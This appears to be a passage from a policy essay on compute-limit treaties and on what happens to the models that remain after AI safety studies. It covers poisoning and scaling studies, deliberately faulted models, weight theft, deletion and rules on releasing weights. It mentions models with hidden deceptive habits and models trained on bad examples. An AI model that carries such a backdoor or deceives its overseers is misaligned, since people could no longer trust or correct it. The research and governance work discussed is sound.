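When the study ends, the laboratory still has fifteen models, each with a deliberate fault. A trained model consists of its weights, the values of its parameters, which are stored in an ordinary computer file. Running the model doesn't use it up, and copying it takes almost no resources. This is the main difference between compute and most of what the older treaties limit. A whale can be killed only once, and a laboratory that tests gas masks uses up its nerve agent. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model would occupy about 290 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive, and four H100s would have enough memory to run it.

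The closest parallel to stored models in the earlier treaties is a culture of bacteria. Bacteria multiply and models can be copied, so the amount stored means little in either case, and a cap on the number of stored models would be pointless. A compute limit restricts the flow of new models, but every run it permits adds to a stock that does not shrink by itself. That stock can even become more dangerous with age, because new post-training and inference methods can get more capability out of old weights.

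Drafters could require a laboratory to delete its models after the study. Deletion would reduce the risk of theft, but inspectors couldn't verify that no copy existed. It would also hinder later research. Souly's team saved compute in follow-up experiments by resuming the training of a public model, Pythia, from its halfway point for 300 steps, about 0.2 per cent of a full run. Tice's team likewise built their ordinary version on a model that other researchers had already trained. If every laboratory deleted its models, others would have to repeat the training to check or extend the results, and the exemption would need to be larger.

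A limit on releasing models is easier to enforce than a limit on keeping them, because publishing weights is visible. It is also more urgent, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Tice's team published all their models, including the one they had trained on bad examples. That seems harmless at 6.9 billion parameters and useful to other researchers. Publishing a much more capable model with a hidden habit of deception would be riskier, and so would publishing a capable model with no fault, because anyone could then retrain it.

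AI Futures Project also favours openness, because it would spare regulators from having to decide what counts as safety research. It proposes that American companies spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 5 per cent at first and 25 per cent later, on safety research. They would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute to improve its products would therefore be using its own compute to help its competitors as well. The starting share is meant to be low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

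Requiring publication is a clever substitute for a purpose test within one country. Under an international cap it could backfire, because published improvements would help everyone train better models with the same compute, so the cap would have to fall faster. Companies might also keep their best methods out of the published work, which would make it less relevant to the models people worry about. A treaty could still require companies to publish their results while restricting the release of model weights.

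For the scaling study, reviewers could let the laboratory publish the 9-billion-parameter models, which are smaller than the largest in the poisoning study. The scaling study's three largest models could stay in a monitored data centre, where other researchers could run tests on them without copying them. MIRI's draft includes part of this arrangement by barring inspectors from removing storage devices from a training site. But it also entitles the treaty's technical body to a copy of any monitored model on request, which creates a second place from which someone could steal it.
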